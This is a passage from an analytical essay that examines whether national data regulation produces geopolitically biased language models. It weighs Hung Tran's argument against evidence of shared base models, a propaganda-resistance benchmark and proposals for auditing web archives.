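Hung Tran, who wrote the Policy Center for the New South brief, thinks that all this protection could make international conflict worse. His argument runs as follows:

1. Governments regulate data for different reasons. The EU wants to protect privacy, China wants to control information, and the United States under Trump treats fact-checking as censorship.
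2. Localisation laws, limits on transfers and blocked websites produce separate national bodies of data.
3. Models trained on nationally approved data reproduce each country's view of itself and its rivals.
4. People and governments rely on these models, which deepens mistrust and makes disputes harder to settle. In a military command system, biased output could contribute to an escalation that nobody intended.

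Tran adds that countries without their own AI industry may have to choose between American and Chinese systems, each with its own biases.

The weakest step in Tran's argument is the inference that these laws will produce separate bodies of data. Many of the laws Tran cites, including the EU's data protection regulation and the Justice Department rule, mainly concern personal records. They could divide medical or financial datasets without dividing the news reports and histories from which a model learns about other countries. Censorship and blocked websites do affect that material, but Chinese developers can still collect foreign pages that ordinary Chinese readers can't open. The training data for JoyAI-LLM Flash, a Chinese model, includes both English and Chinese web text.

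Models from different countries can also be built on the same earlier model. Many developers build on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Ukrainian and Russian models in Kamińska and Klynina's test are all derived from an American one. On the annexation of Crimea, all four gave the factual account exactly 75% in the analytical Russian test, and two produced identical text. Distillation, authorised or not, passes more material across borders.

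This evidence shows that the blocs share a lot of data, but not how much. Frontier AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders can't calculate the overlap between the training data of, say, GPT and Kimi. Even if most of the data is the same, the small amount of text about a particular dispute may still differ, and that text matters most for Tran's argument.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 gave very different answers about China, but the separation of web data is unlikely to be the main reason. Post-training can make a model give hostile or evasive answers even if it was trained on much the same web data as its rivals. Tran's conclusion could therefore hold even if his explanation is mostly wrong, in which case removing barriers to data would do little to bring the models' answers closer together.

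Models' answers don't always divide along geopolitical lines. The government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute built a test of models' resistance to Russian propaganda, described in Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Its questions cover 14 kinds of narrative in English, Estonian and Russian. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 Plus came near the top of 60 models, while models from France's Mistral, which presents itself as a European alternative, landed in the bottom third. None of the models could search the web. Anthropic's models came first, but one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, also judged the answers, which may have helped them even though disinformation experts had checked its scoring.

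A Chinese model can reject Russian claims and still repeat Beijing's, so this test provides little evidence about relations between the United States and China. But the result counts against the idea that a model's country of origin determines which side its answers favor.

Users who compared models trained on different sources, instead of trusting only the one from their own country, would also find some of the errors that models trained on overlapping archives share.

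### How protection looks from abroad

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The clearest example in Tran's brief is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to act against illegal content and disinformation. Europeans see the law as protection for their public debate, but it is seen as extraterritorial censorship and an attack on American companies by the Trump administration, which has sanctioned EU officials involved in the law and threatened tariffs.

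American measures can look much the same to the Chinese government. A ban on Chinese models would protect American users from Chinese Communist Party narratives, but it would also take a large market from Chinese companies. China's content rules began partly as a defence against foreign influence, but they also affect foreigners whenever the Chinese model Kimi answers a question about their country with a Chinese government statement.

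Measures that apply only to a government's own purchases or to one developer's training data give other states less reason to object. Russia loses very little if Tilde leaves 5% of the Russian documents it collected out of TildeOpen's training data. Conflict is more likely when a rule costs foreign companies money or changes what people in another country can read.

International proposals on training data deal mostly with access and standards. In September 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI proposed a "global AI data framework" in its report *Governing AI for Humanity*. The framework would set common definitions and principles for training data, including standards on where the data comes from and how developers use it. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for cooperation on high-quality datasets. Neither document commits governments to leave one another's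 training data alone.

Such a promise would be difficult to enforce, because a state can publish the same article for human readers and for crawlers and claim that it meant the article only for the readers. Governments could more easily agree to support regular audits of public web archives, like DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl. Auditors can count a state's articles in an archive without having to prove why the state published them.
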